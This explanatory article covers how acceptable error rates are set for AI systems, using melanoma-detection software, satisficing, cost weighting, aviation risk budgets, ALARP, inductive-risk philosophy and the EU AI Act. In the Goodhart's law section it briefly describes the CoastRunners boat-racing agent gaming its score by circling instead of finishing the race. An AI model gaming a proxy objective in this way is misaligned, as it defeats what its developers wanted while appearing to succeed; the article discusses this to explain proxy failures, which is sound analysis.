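# Acceptable error tolerances for AI in consequential decisions

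## What is an error tolerance, and how does it differ from an optimum?

An error tolerance is the largest rate or size of error at which a system still counts as acceptable. An engineering drawing, for example, gives both the intended width of a part and how far the finished part may stray from it. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now read medical images, score loan applicants and carry out long tasks on computers. All of them make mistakes, so the people who build, buy or regulate them have to decide how many mistakes are too many. The European Union's AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" from high-risk systems but gives no number.

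An optimum is the best available result on some measure. The best available model may still make too many errors to use, and a model can be well within tolerance even if a better one exists. Both ideas depend on how errors are counted, and the most obvious way to count them can be badly misleading.

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, give the example of an app that claims to detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. In machine learning, accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well without finding a single cancer. If one mole in 500 were a melanoma, it would score exactly 99.8%.

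The app is DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics, and its 99.8% is a different measure. The headline of Associated Press' *AI skin cancer detection app claims 99.8% accuracy rate* (2025) specifies that this is accuracy "in ruling out cancer". Skin Analytics' *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024), a summary of an independent evaluation, gives the same figure as DERM's negative predictive value for melanoma, meaning that 99.8% of the lesions DERM cleared were not melanomas. Dermatologists reached 98.9%. Of the 33,693 lesions in the evaluation, 835 were melanomas, so a program that cleared every lesion would have scored 97.5%. This comparison is rough, because the evaluators adjusted theirs to populations with matching rates of melanoma, but it shows that a good system and a useless one may differ by only a few percentage points when scores are in the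 high nineties.

### Counting errors

Raw counts are more informative. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) reports them for DERM's use in two English hospital trusts. Some of the researchers work for Skin Analytics. In Birmingham, an early version assessed 4,635 lesions that later had a confirmed diagnosis. The table compares its results with those of an imaginary program that always answers "no melanoma".

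| | Melanomas flagged | Melanomas missed | Other lesions flagged | Other lesions cleared | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DERM, version A | 133 | 7 | 1,852 | 2,643 | 59.9% |
| Always "no melanoma" | 0 | 140 | 0 | 4,495 | 97.0% |

A missed melanoma is a false negative, and a lesion wrongly labeled melanoma is a false positive. "Missed" here means that DERM did not label the lesion melanoma, though it may still have referred the patient for another suspected cancer. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a system detects, which for DERM was 133 out of 140, or 95.0%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly clears, which was 2,643 out of 4,495, or 58.8%. The imaginary program has a sensitivity of zero and a specificity of 100%.

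It wins on accuracy because of the base rate, the share of cases in the group under test. The three quantities fit together in one formula:

accuracy = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × specificity

In Birmingham the base rate was 3%, so specificity carried 97% of the weight and DERM's success in finding melanomas hardly counted.

The base rate also affects how likely a flag is to be correct. Of the 1,985 lesions that DERM flagged as melanoma, 133 were melanomas, or about one in 15. These patients' family doctors had already referred them urgently for suspected skin cancer. With the same sensitivity and specificity in a population where one lesion in 1,000 is a melanoma, only about one flag in 430 would be correct. Low base rates are normal in this work. NICE, which assesses treatments and devices for the health service in England, reports in its *Committee discussion* that only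 6% of urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer prove to be skin cancer of any kind.

Accuracy also gives both kinds of error equal weight. A false positive can cause a patient some worry and perhaps a biopsy, while a false negative can leave a cancer untreated. One remedy is to count each missed melanoma as U false alarms. The imaginary program's errors then count as 140U false alarms and DERM's as 7U + 1,852, so DERM does better once U passes 14. Most people would set U far higher. But as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out, even assuming that a valid U exists is a value judgement, since it measures a patient's death and a clinic's efficiency on the same scale.

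### Training objective, decision threshold, acceptance threshold

"Setting the accuracy" of a model involves at least three choices, though people often speak of it as one.

Developers usually train a classifier by adjusting its internal numbers to lower its loss, a single figure that measures how far its predictions are from the correct labels. Lowering the loss is the training objective. A low loss is a good sign, but it does not determine which lesions the software should flag or whether a hospital should use it.

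The trained model produces a probability for each case, and the decision threshold is the probability above which the system acts, for example by referring a patient. DERM has a separate threshold for each diagnosis and reports the most dangerous diagnosis whose threshold the lesion crosses, even when another is more likely. A lesion that is probably a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, is reported as melanoma if its melanoma score is high enough. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error, missed cases or false alarms, but increases the other, and it doesn't require retraining the model. NICE's *Clinical and technical evidence* reports that one melanoma algorithm using iPhone photographs had a specificity of 64.8% when set to catch every melanoma and 78.1% when allowed to miss one in twenty.

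The acceptance threshold is the score on a stated metric that the system as a whole must reach before anyone may use it. Skin Analytics' *Over 230,000 patients assessed across the UK* lists a target sensitivity of 95% for melanoma and 90% for basal cell carcinoma, a more common and less dangerous cancer. The company drew the targets from the best clinical performance in the literature, and its own advisory committee of dermatologists and health economists agreed on them. Between December 2023 and November 2025, the company's system, DERM, detected 97% of 1,889 melanomas. An acceptance threshold of 95% sensitivity is equivalent to an error tolerance of 5% missed melanomas.

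Decision thresholds and acceptance thresholds are easy to confuse because developers set the first to meet the second. Thomas and colleagues report that Skin Analytics set DERM's decision thresholds to reach the software's sensitivity targets. A decision threshold is a probability for one lesion, while an acceptance threshold is a proportion over thousands of lesions. To catch 95% of melanomas, software may have to flag lesions that it rates as only slightly likely to be melanoma.

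### Satisficing

An acceptance threshold divides options into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The American economist and political scientist Herbert Simon built a theory of choice on this idea. Economists of his time usually described a rational person as someone who compares all the options and takes the one with the highest payoff. Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, saw no evidence that people carry out such calculations in choices of any complexity. In one of his examples, a man selling a house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Any offer of at least that amount is satisfactory, and he can take the first one he receives.

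Simon points out that a seller may receive offers one at a time and have to accept or refuse each before he knows the next. The seller can therefore treat both $16,000 and $25,000 as satisfactory, even though he would prefer $25,000 if he had both offers.

Satisficing, a term Simon introduced in 1956, means accepting any option that meets a set level instead of searching for the best one. Optimizing means choosing the option with the highest score on a stated objective. Satisficing can take far less work. Simon estimated that eight moves by each side in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ variations, and found that a player looking only for a clearly good move could manage by examining fewer than 100.

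A seller can optimize the limit itself, so the two are not complete opposites. Simon's appendix shows that the best acceptance price on a given day equals the price the seller can expect if he waits and chooses well afterwards. But to calculate it, he needs the probabilities of all future offers. Real sellers do not have these, so they start high and adjust as offers come in.

Satisficing also works when goals have no common unit. Simon mentions someone comparing two jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness and prestige. An optimizer must first combine these into one score, whereas a satisficer can set a minimum for each and accept any job that meets them all. Skin clinics face the same difficulty when they compare DERM with dermatologists. In one study that NICE reviewed, DERM detected 96.0% of cancers, while dermatologists who saw the patients in person detected 93.8%. That difference could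 be due to chance, but DERM's specificity was only 45.0%, compared with 77.4% for the dermatologists. Even if the extra detections are real, a clinic must decide how many false alarms they are worth before it can rank the two.

There may be no option that meets the limit. Simon expected people to adjust their aspiration level, the point at which they are satisfied, lowering it when good options are hard to find and raising it when they are easy to find. This is sensible in a house sale. But if a hospital's candidate models all miss too many melanomas, the hospital can also decide to use none of them. If it loosened its tolerance to match the models' error rates, the tolerance would no longer protect anyone.

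### Choosing among candidate models

Suppose a hospital is choosing between four models, and 3% of the lesions it sees are melanomas. The figures are invented.

| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 96% | 95.5% |
| B | 97% | 70% | 70.8% |
| C | 96% | 80% | 80.5% |
| D | 99% | 55% | 56.3% |

If the hospital wants the highest accuracy, it picks A, which misses one melanoma in five. Picking D instead gives it the highest sensitivity, but D flags 45% of the lesions that are not melanoma.

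Now suppose the hospital instead sets a band, with a sensitivity of at least 95% and a specificity of at least 60%. It needs both limits because a program that flags every lesion has a sensitivity of 100%. B and C are inside the band, and a satisficing hospital takes whichever it tests first. It might also choose B for reasons that are not in the table, such as a lower price or easier installation. With a band, however, the hospital may pass over a model with far fewer false alarms.

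Combining a constraint with an objective lies between these approaches. The hospital requires 95% sensitivity and chooses model C because it has the highest specificity of the models that pass. Skin Analytics did something similar in April 2022, when it replaced version A of DERM with version B. According to Thomas and colleagues, the company switched because it was confident that version B would still meet the sensitivity targets while clearing more benign lesions. In Birmingham, specificity for melanoma rose from 58.8% to 80.9%, and version B flagged all 58 melanomas it assessed, though the two versions were used on different patients.

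If a developer maximizes specificity subject to a minimum sensitivity, sensitivity will tend to fall to that minimum, because raising the decision threshold increases specificity but lowers sensitivity. The iPhone algorithm that NICE described could catch every melanoma in its test. With a 95% minimum, a developer with that objective would reset it to miss one in twenty and gain 13 percentage points of specificity. The minimum therefore has to be a level of sensitivity that the hospital could accept permanently.

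### Proxy objectives and Goodhart's law

Sensitivity and specificity are proxy objectives, measurable scores that designers give a system in place of what they want. A hospital wants fewer deaths from skin cancer and fewer needless biopsies, but deaths take years to show up, while the hospital can count flagged lesions within months. Thomas and colleagues accept this limit and want monitoring to extend eventually to outcomes such as survival.

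Proxies are unavoidable and often harmless, but a measure tends to become a worse guide once people aim at it. This observation is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. The score and the real goal may rise together over the ordinary range of behaviour. A thorough search for the highest score goes beyond that range, and it can end at an option that scores high for reasons unrelated to the goal.

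Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes a case from CoastRunners, a computer game about a boat race. Developers wanted an agent to finish the race but trained it to maximize its score. The agent got a high score by going in circles and never finished. A weaker agent that followed the course clumsily would have scored lower but served its developers better. Gabriel adds that even when a proxy is almost right, its optimum can be disastrous by the standard of the true objective.

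Simon's house seller stops early because searching uses resources. The designers of the boat agent would want it to stop early even if searching used none, because the proxy fails at the highest scores. Gabriel suggests satisficing as a partial solution for this reason, and mentions quantilizers, agents that pick at random among their better options. How much a limit helps depends on where the designers set it. If they set it at a score that no boat can earn by racing, the agent would still have to go round in circles to reach it.

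## How is the number chosen?

The hospital that required 95% sensitivity could have required 90% or 99% instead. People who set such limits mostly use one of four methods. They put a number on the harm from each kind of error, compare the system with whoever does the job now, divide up a total risk they have already accepted, or keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost far too much. These methods can give different limits for the same system, and regulators often combine them.

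### Weighing the costs of errors

Suppose a model gives a lesion a probability p of being melanoma. If the clinic refers the patient, there is a 1 − p chance that this is a false alarm, which costs C_FP. If it clears the patient, there is a chance p that it has missed a melanoma, which costs C_FN. The expected costs are:

- refer: (1 − p) × C_FP
- clear: p × C_FN

Referring is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_FP is less than p × C_FN. Solving for p gives the best decision threshold, p*:

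p* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Each cost is the extra harm the error causes compared with the right decision for the same patient. C_FN is therefore the extra harm from finding a melanoma late instead of now, and excludes harm the patient would have suffered anyway.

The threshold p* depends only on the ratio of the harm from a miss to the harm from a false alarm. If a miss is 20 times as bad, p* is 1/21, or about 4.8%, so the clinic should refer patients even when their lesions are 95% likely to be harmless. Among lesions right at the threshold, it refers 20 patients without melanoma for every one who has it, because it considers 20 false alarms as bad as one miss. A developer who leaves the threshold at 50% treats the two errors as equally bad.

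The same ratio can be used to rank whole models. The table shows the errors each of the hospital's four invented models makes per 1,000 lesions, 30 of which are melanomas. Errors are again expressed in false alarms, and each model's sensitivity and specificity are in brackets.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | p* | A (80%, 96%) | B (97%, 70%) | C (96%, 80%) | D (99%, 55%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
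| 10 | 9.1% | 99 | 300 | 206 | 440 |
| 20 | 4.8% | 159 | 309 | 218 | 443 |
| 50 | 2.0% | 339 | 336 | 254 | 452 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 639 | 381 | 314 | 467 |
| 300 | 0.3% | 1,839 | 561 | 554 | 527 |

If a miss counts as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the model that does the least total harm is A, which misses one melanoma in five. Model C does the least harm once the ratio reaches about 32, and D once it reaches about 270. B never does. A hospital that finds A unacceptable must either count a miss as more than 32 times as bad as a false alarm or care about something besides total harm.

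Doctors who disagree about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm will also disagree about whether to refer some patients. A lesion with a 3% chance of being melanoma falls below the referral threshold if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, but above it if a miss is 50 times as bad. How much this matters depends on how many lesions fall between the two thresholds, which the clinic can count. The clinic can also work out the ratio implied by its current threshold. If it refers lesions at a 2% chance of melanoma, it is acting as if a miss were 49 times as bad as a false alarm, and its doctors can consider whether they agree.

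The formula also requires an accurate p. If 8% of the lesions that a model rates at 4% turn out to be melanomas, a clinic using a threshold of 4.8% will clear patients it should have referred.

Regulators have used money as a common unit for deaths and other losses, despite the objection that a death and a clinic's time have no common unit. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), put the value of preventing a death at about £1 million in 2001. According to HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the figure came from the appraisal of new roads, and higher values are appropriate for risks people are especially averse to. HSE adds that the figure is not what society or a court might put on the life of a real person, so an agency can agree on a working figure without anyone believing it is the true value.

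Developers can also build a ratio into a metric without stating it. The F-score, for example, combines sensitivity with precision (the share of flags that are correct), and a parameter called β adjusts the balance between them. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that β does not affect the balance linearly, so an outsider will struggle to tell which errors the developer thought were worse. Reporting sensitivity and precision separately is clearer.

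### Comparing the system with people

A hospital that would rather not put a value on a missed cancer can ask whether the software does as well as its dermatologists. It still has to choose a standard, because dermatologists differ. Suppose they detect 94% of melanomas on average and the best of them detects 98%. If the hospital sets the threshold at 94%, it may accept software that is worse than many of its own staff, but at 98% it may reject software that would have improved care for most patients.

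The right comparison also depends on the software's job. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues imagine a hospital where dermatologists check high-risk patients every year, while everyone else sees one only if a family doctor notices something suspicious. Software that replaces the yearly checks should do better than the dermatologists. Software that supports family doctors, or sorts patients so that those most likely to have cancer are seen first, could do worse than a dermatologist and still help. If the software does something that nobody did before, the hospital has no baseline and must judge the harms directly.

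A new method that is slightly less accurate may still be worth using if it is cheaper or faster. The non-inferiority margin is how much worse than existing practice the method may be and still pass a trial. Suppose the hospital sets a margin of three percentage points of sensitivity. The software passes if the whole confidence interval for the difference (software minus dermatologists), the range of values compatible with the trial's data, lies above −3. It would pass if it scored one point below the dermatologists with an interval from −2.5 to +0.5, but fail if it matched them in a small trial with an interval from −4 to +4, because it could still be four points worse.

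The size of the margin is another value judgement, since it sets how many extra missed cancers are acceptable in exchange for the savings. Margins can also add up. If each new product is compared with the one before and is three points worse, the fourth will be 12 points worse than the original dermatologists, even though all four passed.

### Should machines have to be safer than people?

Automated driving is the standard example. A company might show that its cars kill fewer people per mile than the average human driver, but that average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. Suppose, for illustration, that impaired people drive 5% of miles and are 11 times as dangerous as unimpaired drivers. The average risk is then 1.5 times that of an unimpaired driver. A car that is 20% safer than average is still 20% more dangerous than an unimpaired driver, so it saves lives when it replaces an impaired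 driver and causes more deaths when it replaces an unimpaired one.

There are other reasons to hold the car to a higher standard. Unlike human drivers, who make their mistakes separately, thousands of cars running the same software can all make the same mistake on the same day. The company may also have underestimated its cars' crash rate, especially if they have mostly driven on easy roads. And people can question a driver after a crash, but an AI system's decisions are difficult to contest, which Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues mention as a reason why the system's performance might have to be higher.

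The public may also expect more protection. According to HSE, the British government licensed commercial activity centres after four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, because a public consultation showed that people wanted it. It did so even though the historic risk of death in adventure activities was low and Britain normally kept formal licensing for things like explosives and nuclear plants. Regulators could treat automated cars the same way even if the statistics showed that the cars were safer.

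The argument against a stricter standard is that people die on the roads while waiting for cars that meet it. In a hypothetical country where human drivers kill 10,000 people a year, cars that are available now and 20% safer than the average driver would save 1,000 lives a year if they took over half of all driving. If the regulator insists on cars that are 80% safer, and these take ten years to arrive, 10,000 people will die whom the earlier cars would have saved.

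This calculation assumes that early approval doesn't affect when the better cars arrive. If experience on the road makes them available two years sooner, approving the first cars saves another 6,000 lives. But if an early disaster turns the public against automated driving and delays the better cars by five years, the delay leads to 20,000 more deaths, twice the number of lives that early approval saved. People who agree about the value of a life can therefore disagree about the standard because they expect different things to happen after approval.

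The reply is a strong argument against a blanket demand for near-perfection, but it doesn't answer every reason for caution. Doubt about the crash rate justifies a safety margin, which the regulator can shrink as the cars cover more miles. A lower average crash rate would not remove the danger of a shared software fault, which calls for other measures, such as releasing the cars gradually and being able to stop them all at once.

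The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a more general form of the same trade-off, in which tolerating too much risk harms safety and tolerating too little harms innovation. Its example is the Wright brothers, who accepted more risk than anyone would accept in flying today. But they were risking their own lives, whereas pedestrians have not agreed to bear the risks of early self-driving cars.

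### Dividing up a risk budget

Aviation regulators started from the accident rate for all flying and worked down to single failures. The result is one of the best-known tolerances in engineering: each kind of catastrophic failure may happen at most about once in a billion flight hours. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives the history in its guidance to aircraft makers, FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024). British regulators reached the number in three steps, beginning in the 1960s with the supersonic airliner Concorde:

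1. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour.
2. They estimated that the aircraft's own systems caused roughly 10% of these accidents. That left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together.
3. Checking this total meant analyzing every hazard on the aircraft, which they found impractical. They instead assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share: 10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹.

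A failure condition is a dangerous state of the aircraft, such as the loss of all flight controls, and can have several causes. It is catastrophic if it would kill multiple people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives the same derivation in its guidance, *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, and acknowledges that the figure of 100 conditions was assumed "arbitrarily". If regulators had assumed 1,000 conditions, the limit would be ten times as strict. They also based the overall accident rate on existing practice rather than on what passengers ought to accept. EASA's reasoning is that new aircraft should do no worse than old ones.

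EASA allows less serious failures to happen more often. A hazardous failure, which might seriously injure or kill a few people on board, is allowed about once in 10 million flight hours. A major failure, which might greatly increase the crew's workload or cause some injuries, is allowed about once in 100,000 flight hours.

The limit of one in a billion per flight hour applies to each failure condition separately, so the risk to the whole aircraft is higher. Suppose all the aircraft of one type fly 60 million hours between them. A single failure condition at the limit would be expected to occur 0.06 times, while 100 of them would together be expected to occur six times. An engineer responsible for one system therefore deals with a much smaller risk than a passenger, who is exposed to the failures of every system on board.

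The FAA doesn't treat its figure as a target for accident rates, or as enough on its own. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ doesn't justify accepting a failure that experience shows can happen. The design must also prevent any single failure from causing a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The FAA has kept its numbers since the 1970s because aircraft designed this way have had acceptable safety records. In 2022, according to the National Academies, someone who took a jet flight every day could expect to go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. The number is only part of the reason, since it has always been used with backup systems and engineering judgement.

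Budgets are only as reliable as their assumption that failures are independent. Suppose a car has two sensors, each of which misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only one pedestrian in a million. But if a tenth of each sensor's misses happen in fog that blinds both, both will miss at least one pedestrian in 10,000, or 100 times as many. The FAA warns that independence "may not exist in the practical sense" and wants manufacturers to study it specifically.

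The problem is worse for machine learning, because two models trained on similar data may fail on the same images. The National Academies conclude that perception systems built with machine learning will never be perfect and that engineers must design the rest of the system accordingly. An AI developer may also lack both the long record of accidents and the plausible list of ways the system can fail that the British regulators started from.

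Other industries also set limits on risk, and those limits differ. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) collects limits from several fields. For damage to a nuclear reactor's core, it lists one in 10,000 per year for the United States and one in 100,000 per year for France.

### As low as reasonably practicable

A manufacturer that has met a fixed limit has no further reason to improve. British safety law provides a reason by requiring risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal case, Edwards v. National Coal Board, which HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes. An employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a safety measure only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

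ALARP therefore favours safety. Suppose a measure would prevent an expected 0.2 deaths over its lifetime, which is worth £200,000 at HSE's 2001 price. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the measure if it cost £300,000. Under ALARP the employer would probably have to adopt it, because a cost one and a half times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. The employer could refuse the measure if it cost £20 million.

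ALARP is usually combined with an upper limit on risk. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites where major industrial accidents could happen, divides risks into three regions, a scheme it traces to a 1992 document on nuclear power. Risks in the highest region are unacceptable, those in the lowest are broadly acceptable, and those in between are tolerable only if they are ALARP. Unlike the weighing below it, HSE bases the upper limit on the idea that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. If a risk is above the limit and nobody can reduce it, it is unacceptable "whatever the benefits".

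Britain has used both kinds of reasoning to set limits on chemicals in workplace air. As the Health and Safety Executive described it in 2001, a scientific committee first looked for a concentration that workers could breathe every day with minimal risk. If it found one that employers could reasonably achieve, that became the standard. Some substances that cause cancer or asthma have no known safe level. For these, a second committee set a maximum based on what good workplace practice could achieve, taking social and economic factors into account, so exposure below the maximum was not necessarily safe.

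Applied to AI, ALARP could require a hospital to reduce errors further even after its software meets the minimum standard. Model C detects 96% of melanomas, above the 95% minimum, and misses 1.2 melanomas in every 1,000 lesions. Suppose a dermatologist re-read the 100 cleared lesions in every 1,000 that were closest to the decision threshold and found half of the missed melanomas. That is about 170 extra readings for each melanoma found. With only a fixed limit, the hospital could ignore this option, but under ALARP it would have to add the readings unless it could show that the effort was grossly disproportionate to the cancers found.

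The main weakness is the word "gross". HSE's *HID’s approach to ‘as low as reasonably practicable’ (ALARP) decisions* (2025), a withdrawn note for inspectors, requires the disproportion to be gross but does not define the term. An employer whose safety measure costs five times its benefit can't be sure whether the law requires it. The legal basis is also open to question. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality*, an article in the British safety trade press, notes that the 1949 case was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal one, and predates the 1974 act employers must now obey. HSE (2025) is reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but does not intend to change the principles of its framework for tolerable risk.

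What ALARP requires also changes over time. When a better safety measure becomes cheap, leaving it out stops being reasonable, even if the risk has stayed the same. This is useful in a field that changes as fast as AI, but it means a developer can't know years in advance what it will have to achieve. HSE relies heavily on established good practice to settle ordinary cases, but many uses of AI are too new to have any.

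### Average error or the worst-served group

None of these methods supplies the values it depends on. Someone still has to decide how heavily to weigh a missed cancer, which doctor to compare the AI with, how many accidents are acceptable, when a cost is grossly disproportionate, and whose errors to count together.

Suppose a skin cancer model detects 97% of melanomas in a group with 90% of the cases and 77% in a group with the other 10%. Its overall sensitivity is 95%, so it passes a 95% threshold even though it misses almost a quarter of the cancers in the smaller group. A second model detects 94% in both groups and fails. For every 1,000 melanomas, the first model misses 50 and the second misses 60. If every miss is equally harmful, weighing harms favors the first model. A rule that a model may miss no more than 10% of the cancers in any group favors the second, even though it misses ten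 more melanomas overall.

The National Academies explain that machine learning often achieves a low overall error rate by doing worse on rare cases to do better on common ones. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to document accuracy for particular groups as well as overall. But as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note, the Act leaves open whether every group has to reach the acceptance threshold.

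A regulator can set both kinds of limit. In Zamalloa-Chion's list, the American rules for space launches cap the total risk to the public at one in 10,000 per launch and the risk to any one person at one in a million. The second cap stops a launch company from meeting the first by concentrating the danger on a few people.

Even a hospital that cares only about average sensitivity has to check the model's sensitivity in the smaller group, because its patients may differ from those in the test. If that group made up 40% of the hospital's melanoma cases instead of 10%, the first model's overall sensitivity would fall from 95% to 89% with no change to the software.

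## Who decides how much error is acceptable?

To set a tolerance, someone has to judge how bad different mistakes would be. In the 1950s, philosophers of science argued about whether that judgement is part of a scientist's job. The same question now arises for companies that build and test AI systems.

Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot avoid deciding how much error is acceptable. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner compares the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. The drug hypothesis needs much stronger evidence because a mistake could kill people.

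Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Researchers run this risk whenever they choose a significance level for a statistical test. At the 5% level, they will find an "effect" in about one in 20 tests of things that have none. A 1% level would reduce these false alarms, but the researchers would miss more real effects, and they cannot determine from the data which mistake is worse.

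If Rudner is right, developers who declare a model accurate enough have made an ethical decision, even if they don't realize it. Rudner thought scientists become more objective by stating such decisions precisely, because no one can control decisions made unconsciously.

### Can developers just report probabilities?

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey agreed that accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgement. He concluded that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept any of them, and let other people decide what to do.

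His example is a batch of polio vaccine that appears, from a sample, to be free of active virus. A doctor might want it for children and a vet for pet monkeys. The evidence could be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so no single verdict on the vaccine suits both. Always applying the strictest standard doesn't help, because the vet would then have to reject vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. If the scientist gives both the probability that the batch is free of active virus, each can weigh it against what is at stake.

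Rudner had already answered this proposal by arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 99% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99%, and so must again have decided that the evidence was good enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists don't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he considered this one of the strongest objections to his view. He also admitted that his account looks nothing like ordinary science, in which textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching probabilities to them.

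Jeffrey's view gives AI developers a reason to build software that outputs probabilities rather than verdicts. Two clinics that disagree about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm may need to treat the same lesion differently, such as the earlier one with a 3% chance of being melanoma. Software that only labels it "suspicious" or "benign" will be wrong for one of the clinics.

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas defended Rudner by looking at what scientists do before they have a probability to report. They choose methods, classify observations and interpret results, and can make mistakes at each step. Her main example is a 1978 study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic pollutant. According to Douglas's later chapter, *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, three groups re-examined the rats' liver slides over the next 14 years and disagreed about how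 many rats had cancer. Calling too few doubtful slides cancerous makes dioxin look safer than it is and leads to weak regulation, while calling too many cancerous leads to needless regulation. Policy makers who see only the final cancer rate can't correct for these errors.

AI developers face the same problem when they label data. Suppose a test set contains 30 lesions that every pathologist calls melanoma and 10 that they disagree on. A model flags 29 of the clear cases and two of the disputed ones. If the developer counts the disputed lesions as benign, the model's sensitivity is 29 out of 30, or 97%, and it passes a 95% threshold. If the developer counts them as melanomas, sensitivity is 31 out of 40, or 78%, and the model fails.

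A defender of Jeffrey can accept all this and still want developers to choose labels by aiming at the truth. The developer could publish both results, 97% and 78%, and let the hospital weigh the harms. That works well for one disputed choice, but a developer makes hundreds, often without knowing how each affects the result, and Douglas points out that any estimate of the remaining uncertainty can also be wrong. She wants developers to consider who will be harmed if their choices are mistaken, and to discuss those choices openly.

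The argument also extends to broader conclusions about what AI can do. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies it to a contest in which researchers used machine learning to predict people's life outcomes, but the predictions were poor. Wrongly concluding that such outcomes are hard to predict could make social policy less effective. The opposite mistake could lead governments to waste money on algorithms and harm the people they meant to help.

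Jeffrey's division of labor also assumes that each user can make a separate decision, as the doctor, the vet and the two clinics can. But when a company releases a general-purpose model that might help someone build a weapon, it makes one decision for everybody, including people who will never use the model, so somebody has to choose a single limit for them all. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, relies partly on this difference between private and public decisions to defend Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments.

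### The EU leaves the number to providers

The EU's AI Act leaves much of this judgement to companies. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy", and the European Commission has explained that accuracy means how well a system does its intended task. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, the provider (the company that develops the system and puts it on the market) chooses the metrics, justifies them and documents the accuracy it expects. The provider must also consider the state of the art and risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

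In most cases the provider then assesses its own compliance. Some systems, probably including melanoma detectors, need an assessment by an outside organization called a notified body. National authorities can investigate after a system goes on sale and impose fines of up to €15 million. But they will have no official figure to help them decide whether a provider's chosen level was appropriate.

Technical standards normally fill such gaps in EU product law. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply, but it can show compliance in other ways. For Article 15, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are working on prEN 18229-2, which was still in draft in January 2026. It should cover how to select, measure and validate accuracy metrics and what to document. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues don't expect it to say how much error is acceptable, because European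 standards bodies usually avoid hard ethical questions and experts have not agreed on error rates across so many uses.

They also argue that uniform thresholds could not work, since the right threshold depends on the system's job. This is a good argument against a single threshold for all high-risk AI, but a weaker one for letting providers choose, because a regulator could set different thresholds for different jobs, such as sorting referrals and replacing a dermatologist's yearly check.

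These duties do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), the deadline for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include education and law enforcement, moved back 16 months to December 2, 2027. The deadline for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, is in August 2028. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect.

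The amendments did not replace "appropriate" with anything more exact. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU mainly bought itself time. The delay gives the standards bodies longer to finish their work, but providers will still have to choose their own acceptance thresholds.

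### Frontier AI companies rarely state a tolerance

The worst outcomes from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) include a terrorist using a model to make a biological weapon. Nobody can estimate how often such outcomes will occur by counting past cases, the way a hospital does with missed melanomas.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of limit. A risk threshold sets how much risk is too much, for example by capping how far a model may raise the chance of a cyberattack that causes a given amount of damage. A capability threshold is an ability that would make a model too dangerous without further safeguards. Risk thresholds are more principled because they refer directly to harm, but they are harder to check than capability thresholds, which companies can assess by testing the model.

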